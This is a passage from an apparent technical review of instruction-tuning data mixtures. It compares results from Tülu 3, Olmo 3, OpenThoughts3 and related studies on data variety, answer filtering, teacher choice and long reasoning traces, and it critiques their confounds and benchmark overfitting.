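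All these runs used older Olmo 2 models and tested each addition separately, so they can't show how the categories interact in a mixture of two million examples. That mixture may contain enough code to make up for the drop on HumanEval. Some later algorithms choose the shares of all categories jointly.

The order of the two datasets also mattered. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned one early Instruct model from the pretrained base and another from a model already trained on Dolci Think. The second averaged 47.8 over ten tests, against 44.5 for the first, and scored 5.6 points higher on MATH. Its answers were about as short as the first model's and contained no reasoning traces. Training on long reasoning can thus help a model that doesn't write out such reasoning, though part of the gain may come from the extra training.

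More data from a stronger model did not always help. When Ettinger and colleagues continued to fine-tune a Think model on traces from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the Think model's average over ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3-32B outscored it on all ten. They suspect that Qwen3-32B's traces were weaker than those the Think model had already learned from.

### Three mixtures under one training setup

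Readers can't tell from published scores which of two mixtures is better, because developers also use different models and training settings. Djuhera and colleagues therefore trained the same models with the same settings on each of three mixtures: Tülu 3, SmolTalk and Orca-AgentInstruct. SmolTalk has about 1.04 million examples and was designed for small chat models. Orca-AgentInstruct is about the same size and covers tasks from creative writing to code. The researchers then built a smaller mixture, TuluTalk, from Tülu 3 and SmolTalk. The table gives average scores over 14 tests.

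| Training data | Llama 3.1, 8B | SmolLM2, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 31.1 |
| Orca-AgentInstruct | 47.7 | 32.4 |
| Tülu 3 | 50.3 | 35.2 |
| SmolTalk | 51.4 | 35.5 |
| TuluTalk | 51.6 | 35.9 |

Almost two thirds of SmolTalk's one-point lead over Tülu 3 on Llama comes from TruthfulQA, where Lambert and colleagues' scores fell as they used more of their data. Tülu 3 was four points ahead on HumanEval. The two were nearly equal on GSM8K, at 74.4 and 74.8, even though mathematics makes up a much larger share of Tülu 3 than of SmolTalk.

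Increasing the dataset size brought modest gains. A random tenth of either dataset, about 100,000 examples, produced 74% of the full dataset's improvement over the untuned Llama.

To make TuluTalk, Djuhera and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label every example by task and rate the quality of the request and the response. They first tried keeping only the top-rated examples from the two small samples, which left 80,000. This cut the share of requests for information to 12%, from 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk. A model trained on these examples scored lower on programming and on following precise instructions than models trained on either original sample.

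The researchers then relaxed the quality threshold for the neglected task types, which brought back about 3,000 examples. On Llama, GSM8K rose from 66.6 to 69.5 and HumanEval from 48.8 to 51.2, a gain of four problems. The change was meant to restore the IFEval score, but that score slipped from 64.4 to 63.9 on Llama and rose only on the smaller model. The random SmolTalk sample still scored slightly higher overall on both models.

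The recipe did better on the full datasets. TuluTalk has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3 and 23% fewer than SmolTalk. It had the highest average score on all five models the researchers tried, but led the next best mixture by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, so its main advantage is needing less data for about the same result. The GPQA row in the published results is clearly wrong, since it repeats the scores for another reasoning test. The averages fit only if GPQA had different scores, so the mistake does not affect them.

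### When mathematics and code need different examples

A skill-by-skill procedure assumes that the best data for one skill can sit alongside the best data for another. ZTE's NebulaL0 Post-Training Team (2026), in *NebulaExp-8B*, found a conflict between mathematics and code. The team split about a million examples into mathematics, code and everything else, and scored each one in several ways. One score was its length. Another was entropy, which is high when a model is unsure which token comes next. A third was instruction-following difficulty (IFD):

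$$\mathrm{IFD}=\frac{L(r\mid q)}{L(r)}$$

$L(r\mid q)$ is the average loss on the response $r$ with the request $q$ in the model's context, and $L(r)$ is the loss without it. If the request lowers the loss from 0.8 to 0.4, the IFD is 0.5. A value near 1 means that the request hardly helps the model predict the response.

The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 100,000 mathematics or code examples with the highest or lowest scores. The numbers below are differences from Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the model, run with its thinking mode off.

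| Examples selected | Mathematics data: AIME 2024 | Code data: LiveCodeBench | Code data: AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest | +9.6 | +0.3 | +3.3 |
| Highest entropy | +5.8 | −0.9 | +1.7 |
| Lowest entropy | +2.5 | +1.5 | −7.1 |
| Highest IFD | +3.8 | −6.0 | −2.9 |
| Lowest IFD | +1.7 | +0.9 | −5.0 |

Low-entropy code examples gave the highest score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but the lowest on AIME, a mathematics benchmark. The team suggests that predictable responses, closely tied to the request, suit code because its format is strict, while mathematics benefits from examples that require the model to work out more of the solution itself. The team attributes the conflict to the limited capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model but did not test a larger one.

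Some of the evidence is weak. In the mathematics data, the highest- and lowest-entropy selections differ by 3.3 points on AIME 2024, which is one question out of 30. The gap for IFD is smaller. Length doesn't fit the pattern either, because the longest examples helped with mathematics and didn't hurt code.

For its final mixture, the team combined 44,000 mathematics examples, 17,000 code examples and 89,000 others, in proportion to how much each group had improved the benchmarks. This raised the average score from 55.0 to 61.0. A model trained only on "other" examples averaged 59.3. In a separate run on the 150,000 longest "other" examples, the AIME 2024 score rose from 29.2 to 37.5 without any dedicated mathematics data. *NebulaExp-8B* presents this as a sign that long general text improves reasoning. But the score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose from 25.6 to about 64 in both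 runs, and without that test the model trained only on mathematics had a higher average than the one trained only on "other" examples. The team warns that some of the "other" text may resemble ZebraLogic. That seems quite likely, since one source of that text was Dolci Instruct, which contains 160,000 logic puzzles.

Removing examples that failed a check of their answers was simpler and had a comparable effect. In one set of 100,000 examples, removing the 7.1% that failed raised AIME 2025 from 22.1 to 29.2, AIME 2024 from 28.8 to 32.5 and IFEval from 81.2 to 83.4, while MATH500 fell by 0.6. The gains amount to only about two questions on AIME 2025 and one on AIME 2024, but they came from a smaller dataset.

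### Tuning a mixture to its tests

Developers chose the shares in every mixture in this section partly by benchmark scores. When they try many versions and keep the best, some of its lead will be luck. If ten mixtures are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the highest score will be about $1.54\sigma$ too high on average. For the small Tülu 3 model, $\sigma$ was about 0.13 points between training runs, so luck would add only 0.2 points. The three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model scored between 70.0 and 72.6. With that much variation, picking the best of ten would add about two points.

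Repeating the runs reduces this error, but it can't show whether the training data simply resemble the test. Lambert and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 29,980 training examples that cover the same 25 types of instruction as IFEval. A model that learns those types will do well on IFEval even if it hasn't become better at following instructions in general.

To detect such problems, the researchers set aside a second group of tests for every skill except safety and did not look at the scores during development. They designed these tests separately, with prompts closer to the way people write, and excluded any training dataset that overlapped too much with them. For precise instructions, they wrote a new test, IFEval-OOD, with 52 other types of instruction, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. The table shows how the ablated models did on the development tests and the unseen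 ones.

| Part removed | IFEval | IFEval-OOD (unseen) | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Persona prompts | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 |
| Mathematics | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 |
| WildChat | 70.1 | 20.8 | 31.8 | 31.2 |
| Safety data | 71.0 | 17.6 | 32.6 | 32.6 |

The persona prompts added 19 points on IFEval but nothing on new types of instruction. The mathematics data, by contrast, added eight points on MATH and nine on an unseen mathematics test. Many of that test's 56 question categories were probably familiar from training, so the gain is better evidence of transfer to a new test than to new kinds of mathematics. Averaged over five unseen tests, the full mixture scored 29.9, the highest of the five versions but only 0.2 points ahead of the one without safety data.

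Other developers' models have the same gap. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 88.0 on IFEval and 34.5 on the new test. Lambert and colleagues conclude that models in general overfit to IFEval. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because the new instructions may also be harder. The persona ablation is better evidence because it compares models on the same test.

The researchers ran the unseen tests only on finished models, so the results could not influence the mixture. They had no unseen tests for safety, and two of the six safety tests come from the same projects as the training data. However, the model also refused 98% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a test from a separate project, so familiar prompts don't fully explain its high safety score. Neither *Fixing It in Post* nor *NebulaExp-8B* reports a separate set of tests. Both adjusted their mixtures using the same benchmarks as in their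 final comparisons, which makes small leads harder to trust.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained on more types of instruction and kept another test, IFBench, as the unseen one. The gap between the two tests remained after fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 77.9 on IFEval and 30.0 on IFBench, and the 32-billion-parameter model about 84 and 37. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap for the larger model. The requests used in this training combined up to five instructions, drawn from IFEval's types and from a separate training set made for IFBench. The first release scored 89.0 on IFEval and 47.6 on IFBench, and about three times as much reinforcement learning raised these scores to 93.8 and 68.1. The wider range of instructions may explain part of the improvement, but the researchers did not test it separately from the longer training.

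## OpenThoughts3: two question sources against sixteen

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 kept almost every dataset that helped with some skill. Guha and colleagues had a narrower goal, to train a small model to reason at length about mathematics, code and science, and they were more selective. Their best code mixture drew on two sources of questions and beat one that drew on sixteen. They concluded that the quality of the sources matters more than their diversity. But they added sources from best to worst, so the larger mixtures had lower average quality as well as more variety. Experiments that hold quality constant find a larger benefit from variety.

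### Six steps, one change at a time

OpenThoughts is a joint project of several universities and companies that publishes its data and models. For the project's third dataset, Guha and colleagues divided the work into six steps:

1. Find questions in forums, competitions, textbooks and existing datasets, or have a model write them.
2. Choose how many of the best sources to mix.
3. Filter the questions.
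4. Remove duplicate questions and decide how many answers the teacher should write for each one.
5. Filter the answers.
6. Choose the teacher.

For each option at each step, the researchers built a set of 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it. They usually kept the option with the highest average score on eight tests, three in mathematics, three in programming and two in science. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers in every step except the last. The researchers worked on each subject separately, so the training set for a code run contained no mathematics questions, but they tested every model on all three subjects.

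Choosing one step at a time keeps the search manageable, since even the 1,000 or more runs in this project cover a small part of the possible combinations. But it can miss choices that only work well together. For example, a source with many easy questions may be eliminated at the first step even if its hardest questions would have given the best results after filtering.

### From one code source to sixteen

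In the first step, one teacher answered all the questions, but the results still depended heavily on where the questions came from. The best of the 27 code sources was Code Golf, a forum where programmers compete to write the shortest program. A model trained on its questions averaged 38.8, while one trained on the worst source, a set of database queries, averaged 21.6. The untuned model averages about 31, and training on six of the 27 sources lowered its score.

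In the second step, the researchers took the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 code sources and drew the same number of questions from each. The last column of this table shows the average of the scores those sources earned separately in the first step, assuming the researchers ranked them by their eight-test average.

| Code sources | Questions from each | All eight tests | Programming | Mathematics | Science | Same sources separately |
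|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 | 39.9 | 23.1 | 54.5 | 43.1 | 38.8 |
| 2 | 15,800 | 41.3 | 27.3 | 54.7 | 42.1 | 38.6 |
| 4 | 7,900 | 38.6 | 24.2 | 52.2 | 39.8 | 38.0 |
| 8 | 3,950 | 37.0 | 21.8 | 51.9 | 37.7 | 36.9 |
| 16 | 1,975 | 36.4 | 20.8 | 50.1 | 39.1 | 35.3 |

Going from one source to sixteen lowered the mixture's average by 3.5 points, and the average of the separate scores fell by the same amount. Weaker questions could therefore explain the whole decline, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety helps or harms.

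A fairer test would combine sources of equal quality, and the two best code sources come close. They scored 38.8 and 38.4 separately and 41.3 together, which suggests that variety helped. The two best mathematics sources did worse together, scoring 38.1 and 37.4 separately but only 34.3 combined. The average rose to 34.7 with four mathematics sources and 35.8 with eight, then fell to 33.8 with sixteen. Science looked more like code, with 33.7 for two sources and 30.8 for the largest mixture. The researchers call that mixture the "top 16", although they list only 14 science sources.

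Scores also vary by chance more than the published error margins of about 0.4 points suggest, because those margins reflect repeated tests of one trained model and leave out the variation between training runs. Code Golf alone scored 38.8 in the first step and 39.9 in the second. The 1.4-point lead of two code sources over one could easily be luck, but the drop of almost five points from two sources to sixteen is harder to attribute to chance.

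### A good source for these tests

In these experiments, a source's quality is the score of a model trained on it, so a source's rank depends on the tests. A model trained on questions from a physics forum averaged 34.3, while one trained on questions from a biology forum averaged 25.1. One of the two science tests, JEEBench, comes from an Indian engineering entrance exam and has no biology questions. The final science data come from the physics forum and organic chemistry textbooks. Someone curating data for a model meant to help biologists might rank the same sources differently.

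Filtering the questions mattered at least as much as mixing them. For code, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate each question's difficulty and kept the hardest, which raised the average score from 39.7 with random selection to 43.0. For mathematics, they kept the questions to which GPT-4.1-mini wrote the longest responses, and the average score rose from 35.2 to 41.9. The same method added two points in science.

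Questions that need long responses probably lead to longer reasoning traces, so the filtered sets may contain more training tokens for the same number of examples. In a separate experiment with 12,000 examples, Guha and colleagues removed self-correction, identified by words such as "wait", from the traces. The score on AIME 2024 fell from 34.0 to 5.0, and the score on MATH500 fell from 84.0 to 61.8. But the cut shortened the average trace from 11,593 tokens to 328, so it removed most of the reasoning along with the self-correction.

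### Sixteen answers to one question

A teacher model that samples its words at random gives a different solution each time, so a curator can enlarge a dataset without finding new questions. With 16 answers to each question, 31,600 examples require only 1,975 questions. The table shows averages across eight tests. As in the final dataset, the researchers removed exact duplicates from the mathematics and science questions but not from the code questions.

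| Answers per question | Code | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 35.0 |
| 4 | 41.2 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| 16 | 41.3 | 40.1 | 36.2 |

Using a sixteenth of the questions lowered the mathematics score by 1.6 points and slightly raised the scores in the other two subjects. According to the paper's main text, four answers per question work best for mathematics, but the detailed results put one answer first. Guha and colleagues chose 16 answers per question for every subject, partly because this lets them build a much larger dataset from the same questions.

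This agrees with the earlier test in which extra solutions made up for fewer problems. It doesn't show that a model needs few subjects, because the experiment reduced the number of questions without removing a type of question. All the questions in each column came from the same one or two sources.

### Checking the answers

To test whether wrong answers harm the student, the researchers generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter and trained on 31,600 of those that remained. One filter used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer was correct. Another kept the answers that matched the majority answer.

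| Answers used | Code | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| Judged correct by GPT-4o-mini | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| In agreement with the majority | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| All 63,200 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |

Both filters helped a little with code and hurt a little elsewhere. Training on all the answers did about as well as the best filter in every subject, so the researchers dropped the filtering step.

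GPT-4o-mini probably rejected some correct solutions, because it is a much weaker reasoner than DeepSeek-R1 and the earlier filters had selected these questions for difficulty or length. Filtering for correctness also tends to remove hard questions, because the teacher gets more of them wrong, and results from the difficulty filter had shown how useful hard questions are.

Checking solutions may matter more for larger student models. The first OpenThoughts dataset verified most solutions with answer matching and code tests. A 7-billion-parameter model scored higher without this check (45.0 to 41.9), but a 32-billion-parameter model scored higher with it (64.5 to 62.1). NebulaExp-8B also improved when its developers removed examples that failed a check. The OpenThoughts3 result is therefore weak evidence for skipping verification in general.

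### A teacher with lower scores

In the last step, QwQ-32B replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and produced better students in all three subjects, although QwQ-32B itself scores lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the tests. The table shows the average over all eight tests and the average over only the tests in the subject of the training data.

| Training data | All tests, R1 | All tests, QwQ | Same subject, R1 | Same subject, QwQ |
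|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 42.3 | 44.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Mathematics | 41.6 | 44.2 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| Science | 35.9 | 39.1 | 49.0 | 48.0 |

Calling QwQ the "weaker teacher" overstates the difference. R1 averages 65.3 over twelve tests and QwQ 64.2, and QwQ is ahead on the three hardest mathematics competitions. R1's clearest advantage is in science, where it scores 92.3 against 69.9 on JEEBench and 73.7 against 65.0 on GPQA Diamond. Yet R1's student did only one point better on the science tests, and QwQ's student led overall because of its mathematics scores. A teacher's accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a student will learn from its traces.

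Students can also pick up a teacher's formatting errors. A third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, often leaves out the marker that the grading software uses to find a program. It scored under 4% on every programming test, and the student trained on its code answers averaged 0.5%.

### Putting the subjects together

The final dataset has 850,000 mathematics examples, 250,000 code examples and 100,000 science examples. Guha and colleagues took these proportions from the previous OpenThoughts dataset, which had produced a strong and balanced model. They used more than 1,000 runs to choose the contents of each subject, but did not test other proportions.

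One of their own experiments also casts doubt on choosing a subject's data by its average score over all tests. They added the same science data to two code datasets that had very different effects on GPQA Diamond.

| Training data | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | CodeElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 48.8 | 21.8 | 6.3 |
| Code A | 47.3 | 44.6 | 15.9 |
| Code B | 36.7 | 45.8 | 15.1 |
| Science and code A | 52.7 | 20.2 | 15.3 |
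| Science and code B | 52.7 | 20.7 | 14.6 |

Code A's lead of almost 11 points in science disappeared once the mixture contained science data. The selection procedure had favored this kind of transfer, which may add nothing in the final mixture. Adding science data also more than halved the LiveCodeBench score, but hardly changed the score on CodeElo, another programming test. A loss of programming ability should have lowered both scores, so the science data may have changed how the model presents its code.

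The finished model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored far higher than the untuned model on three of the four held-out tests. Scores rose from 8.0 to 53.3 on AIME 2025, from 2.0 to 42.7 on the HMMT competition, and from 16.3 to 51.7 on newer LiveCodeBench problems. These three tests closely resemble the ones used to choose the data. The fourth, a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, covers a wider range of subjects, and the score on it fell from 12.7 to 10.2.

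The dataset also contains no safety examples. On HarmBench, the untuned model gave responses with the highest possible harm rating to 14.5% of harmful requests, while the tuned model did so for 55.5%. The project has since turned to data for models that carry out tasks as agents in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026).

### Variety when quality stays the same

*From Macro to Micro* comes closer to isolating the effect of variety. Its researchers collected 117,000 requests and had a single 70-billion-parameter Llama model write new responses to all of them, so that quality would be similar throughout. They then drew equal-sized training sets with more or less variety from this pool and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on them.

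They controlled variety in three ways, applying each first to the requests and then to the responses. The broadest method groups texts by topic and draws on more or fewer groups. The second labels each text with a few tags, such as its subject or purpose, and counts the tags. The finest counts distinct tokens, leaving out very common ones such as "the" and very rare ones such as names and typos. The table shows how many points the fitted score rose between the least and most varied sets.

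| Property varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of requests | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Tags of requests | 4.9 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Tokens in requests | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Topics of responses | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Tags of responses | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Tokens in responses | 5.4 | 6.7 | 10.1 |

A score of 50 means a judge model rates the responses as highly as those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. More varied topics and tags raised scores at every size. The variety of tokens in the responses had the largest effect, which makes sense because the loss is computed only on those tokens. However, a more varied vocabulary in the requests was associated with lower scores.

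The researchers also measured the variety of the finished sets. One measure is entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of all tokens that are token $i$. $H$ is about 1.39 if a text uses four tokens equally often, and about 0.17 if one of them makes up 97% of the text and the others 1% each. The score had a correlation of 0.58 with the entropy of the responses, but 0.73 with their average length. Longer responses contain more different tokens, so length could have explained the correlation with entropy. But when the researchers held responses to about 500 tokens, the score still rose with variety.

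Other measures, such as the number of different words and phrases divided by their total number, correlated negatively with the score. Counting whole words instead of the model's tokens also removed any clear trend, which is odd if a richer vocabulary helps. The judge was the same Llama that had written the training responses, so it may have favoured students that wrote like it, although the researchers report that other judges agreed. The tests consist of everyday and technical requests, so the gains may not carry over to competition mathematics.

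### How broad a reasoning dataset should be

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Structure Trumps Size*, varied the number of domains in data closer to OpenThoughts3. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on subsets of 54,046 questions with reasoning traces, classified into 53 domains. The subsets covered between 5 and 53 domains. Those with 20 or 30 often gave the best accuracy on the first attempt. With five attempts per problem, more domains generally helped, though the benefit levelled off or reversed in the broadest sets. Adding science and general reasoning to mathematics made little difference on the first attempt and raised five-attempt accuracy by 1.2%.

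A middle range seems plausible because the broadest sets include domains with few examples. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could hold the other properties of the data only approximately constant. They also tested only Qwen models, and some of the tests are small. Their title overstates their results on size, since the full dataset gave the highest reasoning scores. Most of that gain came from the first 10,000 examples, though, and the full dataset lowered general knowledge scores by two to four points.

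### Variety in pretraining

The value of variety may also depend on the stage of training. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on one trillion tokens. For some models, a fifth of those tokens were reasoning data. They compared a varied collection of 336 billion tokens with a small, high-quality one, OpenThoughts3.

After pretraining alone, the model given the varied data averaged 64.1 and the model given OpenThoughts3 averaged 55.0, barely above the 52.7 of a model with no reasoning data. The order reversed in fine-tuning, where OpenThoughts3 gave an average of 45.0 and the varied collection 31.5 across the three models pretrained with reasoning data. Akter and colleagues conclude that pretraining needs broad data to build general abilities, while fine-tuning refines those abilities and depends more on data quality.

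Both comparisons change more than variety. The model trained on 200 billion tokens from OpenThoughts3, which contains only about 14 billion at roughly 11,600 tokens per trace. It must therefore have seen the whole dataset about 14 times, while the varied collection was large enough to avoid repetition. The pretraining software also handled at most 8,192 tokens at once, less than the average OpenThoughts3 trace.

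Answer length is the main confound in fine-tuning. Akter and colleagues fine-tuned on the answers in the varied collection that were longer than 4,096 tokens. The pretraining data for all three models in this table included the varied collection.

| Fine-tuning data | Average | Mathematics | Science | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied collection | 32.8 | 28.4 | 35.2 | 10.2 | 57.6 |
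| Its long answers only | 42.7 | 61.0 | 47.3 | 22.5 | 39.9 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 46.7 | 60.8 | 50.7 | 28.6 | 46.8 |

Selecting long answers closed about 70% of the gap in the average score and all of the gap in mathematics, so much of the apparent advantage of quality over variety comes from longer reasoning. But it also made the model worse at following precise instructions, where the varied collection remained well ahead of both alternatives.

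## Mathematics and a number game: training with and without long reasoning

Akter and colleagues found that training on long answers raised mathematics scores, but the long answers also came with different questions, so either could have explained the gain. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* by training models on the same mathematics questions with and without long reasoning traces. They also trained models on traces from a simple number game. On a hard mathematics competition, the model trained on game traces scored 41.7%, compared with 17.0% for the model trained on mathematics without traces. This transfer depended on long training and a capable starting model. Training on mathematics traces also made models much more likely to answer harmful requests.

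### Four datasets of about 20,000 examples

- Math-CoT has 20,480 questions from an open mathematics collection. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each with a long trace followed by a worked solution, and the researchers kept only responses with a correct final answer.
- Math-NoCoT has the same questions and the same worked solutions, without the traces.
- NuminaMath has the same questions with solutions by humans, which are usually short and sometimes skip steps.
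- Countdown-CoT has Qwen3-32B's long traces for puzzles from Countdown, an arithmetic game.

The name Math-NoCoT is a little misleading, because its worked solutions are short chains of thought. Comparing Math-NoCoT with Math-CoT measures the effect of adding exploration before a finished solution.

In Countdown, the player combines three or four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 11 and 40, and the target is 58. Adding 40 and 11 gives 51, which leaves 7 to make from 3 and 5. Their sum is 8, their difference 2 and their product 15, so this start fails. Going back to 40 leaves 18 to make from 3, 5 and 11. Since 11 − 5 = 6 and 6 × 3 = 18, the solution is

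$$40+(11-5)\times 3=58$$

A long trace includes the failed start, the return to 40 and a final check. It involves no geometry, programming or science.

Ren and colleagues trained base models, which had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Each run made eight passes through its dataset, totaling 640 training steps. The table gives the results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The last row comes from an extra run on 20,480 code examples from OpenThoughts3.

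| Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long traces | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, traces removed | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, human solutions | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long traces | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
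| Code, long traces | 95.7 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 73.5 | 73.7 |

The model trained on Countdown solved about seven more of the 30 AIME problems than the model trained on mathematics without traces. It also scored 3.5 points higher in code and 4.7 higher in science, but lower on MMLU-Pro, which requires more subject knowledge. Training on Countdown lowered the IFEval score by three points, while training on mathematics without traces raised it by more than seven.

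Subject matter still affected the results, as mathematics traces raised the AIME score far more than Countdown traces did, and code traces gave the best programming score by almost 12 points. Yet the code traces also raised the AIME score from 14.7 to 60.3, close to the result with mathematics traces. The code traces came from a different teacher, QwQ-32B, and programming problems often involve mathematics, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subject. Even so, the AIME score depended much more on whether the examples had long traces than on whether they were about mathematics.

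Training on the human solutions lowered most scores and cut the programming score by almost half. Ren and colleagues attribute the gap in results between the human solutions and Qwen3-32B's short solutions to quality. The two sets also differ in style, and a Qwen model may learn more easily from text by another Qwen model. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the programming score of InternLM2.5-20B, which is from a different family, also fell, from 17.6 to 3.9.

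Training on Countdown did not help every model. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 26.0 on AIME after training on Countdown and 13.3 after training on mathematics without traces, but InternLM scored 2.3 after Countdown and 5.0 after mathematics. Ren and colleagues suggest that searching and checking help only a model that has already learned enough mathematics. Qwen3 may also have learned long reasoning in pretraining, and the Countdown traces mainly led it to use that ability.

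### Could the number of training tokens explain the gain?

The datasets have about the same number of examples, and all the runs had the same number of steps. Ren and colleagues did not match the number of training tokens, which is much higher with traces, so part of the gain could come from training on more text.

After training, the model trained with reasoning traces wrote about 5,300 tokens per MATH500 problem, and the model trained without them wrote about 800. If the training responses differ by a similar factor, one pass through the data with traces contains about as many response tokens as six or seven passes without them. The researchers also ran a one-pass experiment with traces.

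| Training data | Passes | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces removed | 8 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Long traces | 1 | 44.3 | 42.2 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
| Long traces | 8 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

At roughly equal token counts, the model trained with traces still led by 27 points on AIME, so extra text can't explain most of the gain in competition mathematics. But its lead in programming shrank to two points, and it did worse in science than the model trained without traces.

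More passes through the short solutions would probably not have closed the gap that remained after eight, because the scores had stopped rising. Between steps 320 and 640, GPQA went from 48.0 to 48.3 and LiveCodeBench from 40.4 to 40.3. A larger set of new questions with short solutions might have done better. The proper control would be to train on enough of these to match the number of tokens in Math-CoT.

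The models also used different amounts of computation at test time. On AIME, the average response was about 3,500 tokens after training without traces, 9,300 after Countdown and 16,900 after mathematics with traces. Training on traces may help partly because the model then writes longer responses, whatever the traces are about.

### Scores fall before they rise

Longer responses did not help at first. The next table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter model during training on mathematics with traces, averaged over three runs.

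| Training step | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

By step 20, the model had learned to keep writing but not to reach a conclusion. Responses that hit the 32,768-token limit usually contain no answer. As training continued, responses became shorter and scores recovered. Programming scores returned to their starting level by step 40, but instruction-following scores took until about step 320.

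Ren and colleagues describe the model's attempts at one geometry problem at two stages of training. At step 40, the model derived an equation it couldn't solve, repeatedly noted the difficulty, and ran out of tokens. At step 640, it made an arithmetic mistake, solved the problem a second way, and found the error when the results disagreed.

The researchers also counted phrases that signal backtracking, such as "wait" and "try again". At step 40, wrong answers to GPQA questions contained 25.7 of these phrases per thousand tokens, compared with 14.7 in correct answers. By the end, both rates were below ten. Counting such phrases is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model is checking its work usefully.

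The depth of the dip depends on the training settings. In a 16-pass run where the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) rose more slowly at the start, the programming score was no more than two points below its starting value at every saved checkpoint, but IFEval still fell to 41.4. Longer training can also eventually lower scores. When the learning rate was twice as high and never reduced, AIME peaked at 56.7 and ended at 37.0.

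### Repeating examples or adding new ones

Ren and colleagues tested whether the recovery comes from more steps or from seeing the same examples again by comparing two runs of 640 steps with 32 examples per step. One made eight passes through 2,500 examples, and the other made a single pass through 20,000. The run with repeated examples scored higher by 13.7 points on AIME, 13.1 on GPQA and 6.3 on LiveCodeBench.

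Training for eight passes through all 20,000 examples did better still, scoring 66.0 on AIME against 61.7 for the repeated small set. The researchers take this as evidence that variety helps. But that run used 256 examples per step, so it processed eight times as much data in total, and variety may not be the reason for the higher score.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found an even larger effect. They trained the base version of Olmo 3 on examples from its own reasoning dataset, always with 51,200 updates of one example each. A single pass through 51,200 examples gave an average of 17% on two years of AIME and GPQA, while 32 passes through 1,600 examples gave 39%. They had tuned the learning rate for the single pass, which, if anything, favoured it.

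Most of this difference may come from the model learning to finish its responses. After a single pass, it completed only 24% of them, which limited its score to about that level. After 32 passes, it completed about 89%. The single-pass model seems to have been stuck in something like the early phase that Ren and colleagues observed, with long responses that never reached an answer.

Scores stopped rising once the model could predict nearly every token of its training responses. After that, Olmo 3's scores stayed level up to 128 passes, while those of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 29.1% at eight passes to 12.4% at 128.

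Training worked even on traces with wrong final answers. With 6,400 updates and 16 passes, models trained on these traces scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.3% for those trained on traces with correct answers, and they also did better on GPQA. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems, where even a failed attempt contains useful steps.

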